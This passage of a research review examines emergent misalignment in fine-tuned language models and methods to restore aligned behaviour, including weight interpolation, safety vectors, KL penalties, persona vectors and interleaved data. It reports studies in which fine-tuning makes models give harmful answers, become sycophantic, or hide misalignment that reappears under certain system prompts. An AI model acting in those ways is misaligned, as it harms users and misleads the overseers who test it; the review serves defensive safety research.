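The main emergent misalignment datasets all reward bad conduct, whereas data that leave room for a proxy goal can consist entirely of correct examples, as Alice's restaurant bookings did. This makes emergent misalignment a biased test of how often runs agree. Data that consistently push towards misconduct should produce more uniform errors than data that fit two goals equally well, where small accidents of training could decide which one a model learns. The BERT models are a better parallel in this respect, because their training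 examples were correct and two shortcuts fitted them about equally well. They split 88 to 12, so most runs still agreed.

Some data without malicious content also cause misalignment. *Position* reports that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological preferences. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions and found that even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though less than those with the fewest. These datasets show that an error can spread without bad examples, but they don't test whether a model learns an intended goal or a proxy for it.

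Efficiency and stability could matter in the ambiguous case too. If learning the proxy takes a smaller weight change than learning the intended goal, most runs may learn the proxy even though the data favour neither. But a model that already pursues the intended goal should need no change to keep it, so starting from an aligned model might favour the intended goal instead. Results on emergent misalignment can't show which effect is stronger, because the training data there rule out keeping the original behaviour.

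Interpolation needs a starting model without the error. The adapter tests met this condition for broad misalignment, but the tests by Domingues and colleagues did not meet it for deception, because their starting models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the prompts.

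## Does interpolating back towards the aligned model restore its behaviour?

Experiments on language models have found that averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from usually restores much of the lost tendency to refuse harmful requests, while sacrificing little of the new skill. This doesn't show that the original disposition was protected, because an average can look like a good compromise even when it wasn't.

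### Three possible outcomes

Suppose we measure a skill and a disposition in the aligned model, the fine-tuned model and a model that averages their weights. The averaged model may score higher than both endpoints on one measure, as averaged CLIP did on ImageNet. It may offer a better trade-off than either endpoint without scoring higher than both on anything. Or it may only undo part of the fine-tuning, regaining some of the disposition and losing a similar share of the skill.

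To test whether averaging offers a better trade-off or only partly undoes the fine-tuning, we can compare the averaged model with what a developer could get without merging, by sending each request at random to either the aligned or the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model receives 70% of the requests, the system keeps 70% of the skill that fine-tuning added and undoes 30% of the harm. These two percentages always add up to 100% under random choice, so the averaged model offers a better trade-off if its percentages add up to clearly more than that.

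### How saturation produces a good compromise

A better trade-off can still have a trivial cause. A logit is a score that a model turns into a probability through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability curve flattens out (saturates) near 0 and 1. Suppose that, as α goes from 0 to 1, the logit for using a new skill rises linearly from −2 to 4, while the logit for an old disposition falls linearly from 4 to −2.

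| α | Skill logit | Disposition logit | Probability of skill | Probability of disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (aligned model) | −2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 4 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

At α = 0.5 each probability is 0.73, while the mean of the endpoint probabilities is only 0.55. The averaged model keeps 71% of the skill and undoes 71% of the harm, a total of 142%. Nothing in the example protects the disposition, whose logit falls at a constant rate. Between α = 0 and α = 0.5, the disposition's logit falls by 3, but its probability falls by only 25 points because the logistic curve is flat there. The skill's logit rises by 3 and its probability rises by 61 points.

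If both logits ran between −4 and 2 instead, the midpoint would give each a probability of 0.27, while the mean of the endpoint probabilities would be 0.45. The average would then look like a bad compromise, although the weights had moved in the same way.

The effect is larger when a model always gives its most likely output, as many tests require. In the table's example, the skill's logit is positive above α = 1/3 and the disposition's is positive below α = 2/3, so the model would score perfectly on both anywhere between those values.

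Saturation can't explain an average that beats both endpoints on one measure, because each probability in the example only rises or only falls. The variance account, the feature account or luck might explain it. Researchers who try nine values of α and report the best score on the same test will sometimes find a small peak by chance, so it matters which data they used to choose α.

### Which model should be the other endpoint?

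WiSE-FT averaged the fine-tuned CLIP with the pretrained one because the pretrained model was the one that handled unfamiliar images well. A language model acquires many of its intended dispositions later. Let P be the pretrained weights, a the change made by alignment training and t the change made by fine-tuning. The aligned model is then P + a and the fine-tuned model P + a + t. The two possible averages are

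with the aligned model: P + a + α·t

with the pretrained model: P + α·a + α·t

At α = 0.5, averaging with the pretrained model halves the alignment change along with the fine-tuning change.

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) found that the pretrained Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 22.6% of a set of prompts written to provoke harmful ones, compared with 98.8% for its aligned version. They also tried moving the model towards the pretrained weights by shrinking both the weight change from alignment and the one from training on medicine or finance, but this made the results worse.

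The aligned model is a better endpoint, but it can have faults. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to about 9% of one set of harmful requests before any further fine-tuning.

### Merging with the aligned starting model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned three aligned models with low-rank adapters on four tasks: reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with its starting model, using the WiSE-FT formula. The training data contained no harmful requests, so the experiment tests whether averaging repairs a disposition that fine-tuning has overwritten by accident.

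They tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and picked the value with the best task score on held-out validation data. They didn't use the safety tests to choose α, which makes the safety results more trustworthy. To test safety, they sent the models two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and used a classifier called WildGuard to count the harmful answers. The table gives the rates of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, averaged over the four tasks.

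| Starting model | Aligned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Average (%) | Harm undone (%) | Tasks where the average beat both endpoints on task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 1.2 | 16.6 | 4.3 | 80 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 46 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 57 | 3 of 4 |

The averaged models scored higher on the task than both endpoints in 9 of the 12 combinations, much as averaging had done for CLIP on ImageNet. On reasoning, for example, LLaMA-3 scored 61.3% before fine-tuning, 67.8% after fine-tuning and 69.2% when averaged. The validation data for this task came from a different collection than the test data, so the choice of α doesn't easily explain the gain. Most of the gains were small, though, and the researchers tried nine averages but only one fine-tuned model.

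The averages were mostly between the endpoints on safety. Only one had a lower HEx-PHI rate than both, by about one answer in a thousand. Overall, averaging undid about 74% of the harm that fine-tuning had added. The largest contribution came from LLaMA-3 fine-tuned on patients' questions, which raised its rate from 1.2% to 38.9%. Averaging cut that to 4.1% with no loss of task score. Without this case, averaging undid 57% of the harm. This is still a better trade-off than random choice would give, because the averages also kept nearly all of the skill and often added to it.

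Results on the same task show that choosing α by task score alone can produce a model that has recovered little of its safety. Farn and colleagues also tested DARE, which drops some weight changes at random and enlarges the rest, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. With the same selection rule, both methods had slightly higher task scores than the plain average, but their HEx-PHI rates were about 23% and 24%. The validation data may have favoured a larger share of the fine-tuned model for these methods.

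Averaging also restored behaviour unrelated to harmful requests. Fine-tuning made LLaMA-3 worse at following precise instructions about the form of an answer, especially after training on reasoning and patients' questions, and averaging returned this ability close to its original level. This suggests that averaging recovers overwritten behaviour in general rather than safety in particular. However, some of the 11 harm categories in HEx-PHI showed no improvement.

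### A second group's results

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Farn and colleagues' method as a baseline for their own. They fine-tuned four aligned models on school mathematics and on medical research questions, then measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI and on another set of requests, DirectHarm. The percentages in the table come from their scores. A figure above 100 means that the averaged model gave fewer harmful answers than the aligned model, and a negative figure means that it gave more than the fine-tuned model.

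| Model and task | Skill kept (%) | Harm undone, DirectHarm (%) | Harm undone, HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 69 | 80 | 67 |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 53 | 59 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 74 | 87 | 110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 68 | 76 | 81 |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 93 | 111 | 51 |
| Qwen-2-7B, medicine | 82 | 108 | −76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 50 | 56 | 46 |
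| Qwen-2.5-7B, medicine | 79 | 88 | 57 |
| All eight combined | 65 | 82 | 60 |

In all eight cases here, the averaged model scored below the fine-tuned model on its task and above the aligned one, so the peaks that Farn and colleagues found may depend on the tasks, the training length or how α was chosen. The combined totals are 147% with DirectHarm and 125% with HEx-PHI, so the averaged model usually offered a better trade-off than random choice. However, these totals do not clearly exceed the 142% that saturation alone gives in the worked example. For Qwen-2.5 on mathematics the totals were about 105% and 96%, so averaging did little more than undo part of the fine-tuning.

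Individual percentages are noisy when fine-tuning added little harm. The −76%, for example, comes from a model that gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 13.2% after it, and 14.5% after interpolation.

SafeMERGE, proposed by Djuhera and colleagues, did better. It merges only the layers in which the fine-tuning change points away from the direction of alignment training. After fine-tuning on mathematics and merging, Llama-3.1 scored 78.5% on the mathematics task, slightly more than before merging, and gave harmful answers to 8.8% of DirectHarm prompts, compared with 11.3% for the aligned model. However, the fine-tuned model was merged with a copy of the aligned model that had extra training on refusing harmful requests, rather than the aligned model itself, which could explain why harm fell below its original level. The threshold for choosing layers may also have been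 selected using the reported test scores, since the plot of the best threshold for Qwen-2 uses the same mathematics and DirectHarm scores that appear in the results.

### Adding the alignment change back

Interpolation removes the same share of everything that fine-tuning changed. Another approach leaves the fine-tuning change whole and adds a separate correction. An early version is RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. They deliberately trained a copy of the aligned model to answer harmful questions, and took the difference between the aligned and the unsafe weights as a "safety vector". The repaired model is

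θ_tuned + γ·(θ_start − θ_unsafe)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. They kept γ at 0.5 for every task.

RESTA was tested on copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average rate of unsafe answers to the HarmfulQA questions from 1.5% to 10.6%, and RESTA brought it back to 1.5%. When the models were fine-tuned with low-rank adapters instead, RESTA cut the rate from 18.2% to 5.9%. The loss of skill was small. In the models with all the weights trained, for example, the score on code fell from 18.3% to 17.7% and the score on mathematics rose from 31.4% to 31.8%.

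This is a better trade-off than interpolation usually gives, possibly because the correction avoids interfering with the task. One of the safety tests is unreliable, though, because Bhardwaj and colleagues built the unsafe model from 100 questions in CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that they also used for scoring. HarmfulQA and the other two sets don't have this problem.

Thakkar and colleagues made a similar addition with a method called MergeAlign. They used medicine and finance experts that other researchers had made from the pretrained Llama-3-8B by further training. These experts had never had alignment training, so there was no lost behaviour to restore. MergeAlign takes the pretrained model, P, and adds both the expert's change from it, d, and the aligned model's change, a, to get P + d + a. The midpoint of the expert and the aligned model would be P + ½·d + ½·a, so MergeAlign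 isn't an average and goes twice as far from the pretrained model.

They also merged the medical expert with the aligned model by SLERP, which is much closer to an average. The table shows the mean score on five medical datasets and the share of answers to the provocative prompts that were safe.

| Model | Medical score (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 51.6 | 22.6 |
| Aligned (α = 0) | 58.1 | 98.8 |
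| SLERP, α = 0.3 | 61.7 | 88.5 |
| SLERP, α = 0.7 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Medical expert (α = 1) | 61.4 | 29.7 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 |

Choosing between the two endpoint models at random would give 78% safe answers at α = 0.3 and 50% at α = 0.7, so SLERP did clearly better. A straight line between the logits of the two endpoints would give 94% and 67%. Saturation therefore explains much of SLERP's advantage, but not its exact shape. Both SLERP models also scored less than a point above both endpoints on medicine.

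MergeAlign kept nearly all the expert's skill and nearly all the aligned model's safety. But the two models differed by only about three points on medicine to begin with, so there was little skill to lose. By default, the method gives both changes a weight of 1, which leaves little room for tuning. Thakkar and colleagues chose their main SLERP setting, which varies α by layer, because it scored best. They appear to have compared settings on the same medical and safety benchmarks they report.

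MergeAlign also failed in one case, when Thakkar and colleagues combined the aligned Qwen-2.5-7B with its mathematics version. The merged model was worse at mathematics and less safe, although the same method had made a coding model safer with little loss of skill. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning depends on weights that tolerate little change. The geometric account would suggest a loss barrier, but they didn't test for one.

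### Repairs after harmful fine-tuning

Most of these tests used fine-tuning data with no deliberately harmful examples. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applied RESTA to models trained on harmful examples and found it much less reliable. The table shows the share of safe answers to harmful requests after five passes through the data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B, no repair (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, RESTA (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, no repair (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, RESTA (%) |
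|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18 | 99 | 3 | 10 |
| 500 harmful examples | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Mathematics plus harmful examples | 12 | 21 | 1 | 50 |

The three harmful datasets differ in content as well as size, so we can't attribute the failures to the number of examples alone. Li, He and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in merging methods, where a weak correction leaves the harmful behaviour in place and a stronger one damages task performance.

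Saturation is one possible explanation. In the worked example, the disposition's logit was −2 after fine-tuning, and a correction of 3 would raise it to 1, a probability of 0.73. If harmful training had pushed the logit down to −8, the same correction would raise it only to −5, a probability below 0.01. The two fine-tuned models would look almost equally unsafe, with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.0003, but would need very different corrections. A developer therefore can't tell from a safety score near zero how far the disposition has moved.

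*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a different correction, applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Harmful answers stayed common at low correction strengths, then dropped sharply to near zero once the strength passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests. The useful range, roughly 1.0 to 1.2, came from these same results, and it might differ for another model or dataset.

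Li, He and colleagues' method, TRACE, avoids choosing a strength for each model. They simulate harmful fine-tuning and, as the model gets worse, train one small adapter to restore refusals at every stage while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. Adding this adapter to the fine-tuned models gave between 94% and 100% safe answers, and task accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. A single weight change can therefore restore refusals after severe damage. But the adapter learned from examples of refusal, so we can't credit the recovery to averaging.

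### Interpolating emergently misaligned models

The adapter experiments of Zhou and Rodolà come closest to testing interpolation on emergent misalignment. With an adapter, interpolating with the starting model means multiplying the adapter's weight change by α. They ran this as a control, and also mixed each misaligned adapter with a random one of the same size, which should add little behaviour of its own. The table shows what share of the broad misconduct and of the narrow misconduct (the bad advice itself) remained when the misaligned adapter made up 75% of the mixture.

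| Model and training data | Broad misconduct left (%) | Narrow misconduct left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 60 | 68 |

The broad misconduct always faded at least as fast as the narrow misconduct. In mixtures with benign adapters, it faded significantly faster in 44 of 56 comparisons and significantly slower in none. Just shrinking the adapter gave the same ordering. Zhou and Rodolà reported the whole range of mixtures rather than only the best one, so selection can't explain this result.

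The narrow behaviour in these experiments was itself harmful, so they can't show whether interpolation would preserve a useful skill. If such a skill behaved like the narrow misconduct, then by the same arithmetic as before, interpolating the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B would keep 67% of the skill and undo 62% of the broad harm, a total of 129%. The total for the financial adapter would be 101%, no better than random choice.

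They attribute the difference to the adapter storing the narrow behaviour more redundantly. When they kept a random 60% of an adapter's weight changes, about 20–30% of the narrow misconduct survived, but never more than about 10% of the broad misconduct. When they instead kept the largest 25% of the changes, most of both survived.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before broad misalignment appears, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while retaining over 90% of task performance. This is a further reason to expect that interpolating back a little would lose almost no skill. In the terms of the logit example, the skill is already on the flat part of its curve when the disposition starts to break down. Only 2 of the 12 open models in that study became misaligned consistently, so the evidence for this pattern comes from few cases.

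Restoring aligned behaviour may not require moving all the weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of five attention heads in a misaligned model with those of the same heads in the original model substantially reduced misaligned answers, compared with replacing random heads in the same layers, without making the answers less coherent. Three of the top five heads were the same across three separately fine-tuned models. The intervention changes the heads' outputs while the model runs, so it is only loosely comparable to averaging weights, but it suggests that averaging all the weights equally may undo more of the fine-tuning than necessary.

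A repaired model can also pass the standard questions and still misbehave in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example in which the repair was further training instead of merging. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, after which its rate of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions fell to about 0.1%. When the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, resembled the coding data, misalignment came back on two of the eight.

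Merging carries a similar risk because the narrow misconduct outlasts the broad kind, so tests of an interpolated model should also include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Zhou and Rodolà leave to future work whether the broad misconduct still fades first when all of the model's weights are averaged.

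## Does staying close to the starting model preserve its dispositions?

Interpolating a fine-tuned model back towards its starting model shortens the distance between them. Subtracting θ_start from both sides of the interpolation formula gives

θ(α) − θ_start = α·(θ_tuned − θ_start)

At α = 0.5, the averaged model is halfway between the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights. If closeness to the starting model protects an aligned model's dispositions, developers could also keep the model close during fine-tuning by adding a loss penalty on changes to its weights, internal features or outputs.

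### What each kind of closeness limits

A weight penalty adds a term to the loss proportional to the squared distance from the starting weights, with strength λ. If the task loss is quadratic with curvature h in some direction, training with the penalty moves the weights a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to the minimum in that direction. With λ = 1, they move 90% of the way where the curvature is 9, but only 9% where it is 0.1. Interpolation at α = 0.5 moves them 50% of the way in each of these directions. A weight penalty therefore mostly cancels movement that hardly helps the task, so it should protect a disposition better than interpolation if the damage comes from such movement.

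Staying close to the starting weights limits how much a model's behaviour can change on any input, because the same weights process every input. But the limit depends on how sharply the outputs change as the weights move, and in a large language model they change extremely sharply in some directions. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in several models, and every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

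A feature penalty keeps the model's activations on the training inputs close to those of the starting model. It doesn't limit the activations on other inputs, and the model may use the same features differently. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. Such a model could represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

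An output penalty usually measures the KL divergence from the starting model, as in the training of Soligo and colleagues' narrowly misaligned model. If the KL divergence over whole answers to a prompt is 0.02, the probability of any kind of answer, such as a refusal, can differ between the models by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token answer has a total of 2, and the bound becomes 1, which rules out nothing. The bound also applies only to the prompts on which the developers measured the divergence.

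Keeping a model's outputs close to the starting model's on some prompts can still keep them close on other prompts that share internal representations. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that new facts interfere with stored ones through such shared representations. A KL penalty suppresses this interference directly, even for subjects outside the training data, whereas a weight penalty protects all stored facts equally rather than giving vulnerable ones more protection. This analysis covers factual knowledge, and dispositions may behave differently.

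### Defences during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences a company could apply when fine-tuning models for customers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with low-rank adapters on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence had to prevent misalignment on general questions while letting the model learn the narrow bad behaviour, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach.

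The KL penalty compares the model with the aligned starting model on the customer's own training data. LDIFS, a feature penalty, compares the two models' activations at every fifth layer. Two other defences supply the bad trait from outside during training, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to acquire it. Preventive steering adds a "persona vector" to the activations, which is the mean difference between the model's activations when it acts evil and when it acts helpful. Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt describing the assistant as evil and malicious. The company removes the vector or the prompt after training.

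Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful answers into the customer's data. An improved version, Interleaving++, selects answers that are likely under the aligned model but unlikely under deliberately misaligned models, then drops refusals. An earlier version of the study also tested SafeLoRA, which projects the finished adapter onto the weight change from alignment training.

The table gives averages over the four datasets, calculated from the separate results. The interleaving rows use 5% extra data.

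| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Bad answers in the training domain (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| Feature penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 20.5 | 3.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

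Each method's score is the percentage of narrow learning it keeps plus the percentage of broad harm it undoes. SafeLoRA scores about 99%, no better than the 100% that random choice would give. The KL penalty scores 143%, the persona vector 159% and Interleaving++ 197%.

The feature penalty did almost nothing, and raising its strength a hundredfold barely changed any result. It may never have been strong enough to hold the features in place, so this is weak evidence against the idea that keeping features close to the starting model's preserves its dispositions.

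Raising the strength of the KL penalty, λ, from 0.03 to 0.3 cut the average rate of broad misalignment from 10.7% to 0.04% and the rate of narrow bad answers from 34.4% to 4.5%. Broad misalignment faded before narrow bad answers, as it did when Zhou and Rodolà diluted their misaligned adapters. Kaczér and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the same tests they report, and each score on these datasets comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

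The results on Qwen2.5-32B were similar. Broad misalignment averaged 30.3% with no defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty, 0.6% with the persona vector and 4.5% with Interleaving++. Increasing the extra data from 5% to 20% cut the Interleaving++ rate to 0.8%. Inoculation prompting, which had only a modest effect on the smaller model, reduced the rate to 4.5%.

### Which defences hindered harmless learning?

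The KL penalty in this study resists change on the same data the customer wants the model to learn from. To test how much this matters, Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic tasks in which the symbols swap meanings, so that "+" might mean "multiply". On the three levels with swapped symbols, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning but 0% or 1% with the KL penalty, the same as without any fine-tuning. The penalty didn't hurt learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

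Persona vectors had no such problem with ordinary fine-tuning. Over five runs on the Faroese task, the vector even raised the score from 40.7% to 48.9%, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. But it failed badly when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
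| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 90.7 |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7 |
| With KL penalty, weight 1.0 | 61.3 |
| With persona vector, strength 5 | 38.3 |
| With 5% interleaved data | 91.3 |
| With inoculation prompt | 91.0 |

The persona vector may have failed because it corrupts the answers the model learns from, so few of them earn a reward.

None of the defences takes much extra compute. The KL penalty requires one more pass through the network with the adapter switched off. Computing a persona vector takes under an hour on one graphics processor. Interleaving adds compute in proportion to the extra data, and the selection step in Interleaving++ would take an estimated 0.7 processor-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning jobs.

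Interleaving did best overall without any penalty for moving away from the starting model. However, one variant, on-policy interleaving, does train for output closeness on the extra prompts, because the aligned model writes the answers. Minimising the usual loss on those answers is the same, apart from a constant, as minimising the KL divergence from the aligned model on those prompts. On Qwen2.5-32B this variant gave 5.1% broad misalignment, about the same as ordinary interleaving, and cut incoherent answers from 7.4% to 1.8%. The model's answers to the customer's own prompts remain free to change, which may explain why the method doesn't hinder narrow learning as the KL penalty does.

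### Protecting behaviour with a few good examples

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, asked how well developers can limit the spread of a new behaviour when they have only a few examples of the behaviour they want to protect. Their aligned data made up less than a quarter of the training data and covered only some of the situations in which the model might go wrong.

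They compared seven methods. Two use the aligned examples as training data, either by mixing them in (sometimes with extra weight) or by training the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Two penalize drift from the starting model on those examples, one using KL divergence and the other using changes in internal representations. The other three restrict the direction of weight changes. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient from the aligned data, O-LoRA pushes the adapters for the two kinds of data into separate subspaces, and SafeLoRA works as described above.

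In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with about 300 helpful, honest and harmless examples available to protect its general behaviour. Across the methods tested, the better the model learned the medical behaviour, the less aligned it generally stayed on general questions. When the aligned examples were mixed in at normal weight, the model fit them but still misbehaved elsewhere. Giving them enough weight to prevent this reduced task performance. The KL penalty had the best trade-off, and longer training improved that trade-off.

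This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who found interleaving better than a KL penalty. But Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to the aligned examples, leaving the medical answers free to change. Their mixed-in data were also weaker, because they came from a set built for comparing pairs of answers, and some of the preferred answers were good only relative to the alternative. A more varied set of safety examples worked better when mixed in.

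Their other experiment is closer to the problem of proxy goals, because every training example was correct. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answer was always correct, so "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" fitted the data equally well.

The model improved at mathematics, including on related problems that weren't in the data. It also became more sycophantic about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. The researchers counted only cases in which the model confirmed a wrong claim after answering the plain question correctly, so ignorance can't explain the result. The test measures a disposition to agree with users, but it doesn't show that the model pursues approval as a goal.

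The researchers tried to protect the model with examples of an assistant correcting users about capital cities. Such narrow data tended to protect only related topics, and only corrections about divisors stopped sycophancy about divisors. Results varied widely between runs, so it is hard to rank the methods in this experiment. SafeLoRA did poorly. The researchers suspect that the weight change from alignment training points towards behaviours such as refusal but not away from sycophancy, which the same training may have strengthened.

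A similar pattern appeared in a toy task where the model had to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger word. Fine-tuning swapped two colours only for trigger words about positive emotions, but accuracy for all other kinds of words fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category did little for the rest. Adding five words from that category also raised accuracy in categories without any examples. Keeping outputs close to the starting model's on a few examples may therefore protect very little, even when the outputs match perfectly on those examples.

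### Distance or direction?

To separate distance from direction, Chen and colleagues moved models' weights by equal distances in different directions. Moving in random directions left scores unchanged within a region they call a basin, but beyond it the models' abilities collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions keep the safety score intact at one modest distance. They then rescaled the weight changes from fine-tuning to the same length as the random ones. The change that produced an official variant of the model, fine-tuned on data similar to the original's, behaved much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on general instruction data from another source gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.

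Safety depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its distance. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stays safe when its weights move far along the direction of its alignment training, but loses safety quickly when they move along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety collapses abruptly at the edge of the basin, while capabilities usually decline gradually. If so, interpolation should restore safety within a narrow range of α, and a model just inside the edge could lose it again after a little more training.

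Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of which directions matter. They measure the damage to a disposition as the KL divergence from the starting model on prompts that test it. For a small weight change Δ, this is approximately

damage ≈ ½·Δᵀ·F·Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the output probabilities change along each direction. Suppose F has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of length 0.1 does damage of 0.5 in the sharp direction, and the model would have to move 100 times as far in the flat direction to suffer the same damage.

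Using 100 safe answers, Springer and colleagues found that most of the curvature lies in a few directions. If a model with 7 billion weights had 1,000 of these sensitive directions, only about one part in 7 million of a random step's squared length would fall in them. Fine-tuning often damages safety, so its steps can't be random in this sense. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, look for the cause in training history. In their account, large early phases shape the dominant behaviours, and harmless fine-tuning partly undoes what came later.

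Springer and colleagues instead point to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If g is the gradient at the start, the weights after a short training time t have moved by approximately

−t·g + ½·t²·(∇g)·g

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, the second term may have one, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. The displacement in those directions then grows as t², and the damage grows as the square of the displacement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 16.

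This would explain why blocking the sensitive directions at the start of training isn't enough. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) notes that earlier studies failed to preserve safety even when they froze the weights most important for it. But the theory's result holds for short training times, and only if the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. It therefore doesn't show that damage is inevitable in general, although Springer and colleagues sometimes suggest it does. Their experiments don't measure that turning or the fourth-power growth.

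They do test, in two small models, whether overlap with the sensitive directions correlates with harm. A judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fully fine-tuning LLaMA-3.2-3B on 100 random examples of general instructions raised its score from 1.11 to 1.76. Another 100 examples from the same collection, picked by their gradients as likely to damage safety, raised it to 3.70, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

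Their overlap score, which applies the damage formula to the whole weight change, separated most of the harmless datasets from the damaging ones after full fine-tuning. It failed to separate those 100 selected examples, and it wasn't clearly related to harm for low-rank adapters. The score also isn't divided by the length of the weight change, so a high value could reflect a longer change, a more damaging direction or both.

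### What this predicts for interpolation

Interpolation shortens the fine-tuning change without altering its direction. In the formula of Springer and colleagues, multiplying Δ by α multiplies the damage by α², whatever the direction. If the fine-tuned model minimizes a quadratic task loss, interpolation keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement. At α = 0.5, the averaged model keeps 75% of the improvement and undoes 75% of the damage. This is a good compromise, but as with saturation, nothing in the calculation protects the disposition in particular.

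The fourth-power law also predicts that a run stopped halfway, after moving about half as far, does 1/16 of the damage of the full run. Interpolating halfway back from the end of the full run to the starting weights should leave 1/4 of the damage. Both models are about equally far from the starting weights, but the interpolated one keeps half of the late drift into the sensitive directions. If the theory is right, stopping early should preserve dispositions better than interpolation at the same distance. Springer and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

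Neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Azarbal and colleagues tested interpolation, but results on bad medical advice allow a rough comparison. Zhou and Rodolà's medical adapter for Qwen2.5-14B, diluted to 75%, kept 67% of its narrow misconduct and 38% of its broad misconduct. The KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B left 69% of the narrow misconduct but only 8% of the broad misconduct, and Interleaving++ left all of the narrow misconduct and 7% of the broad. These results favour the training-time defences, but the models and evaluations differed.

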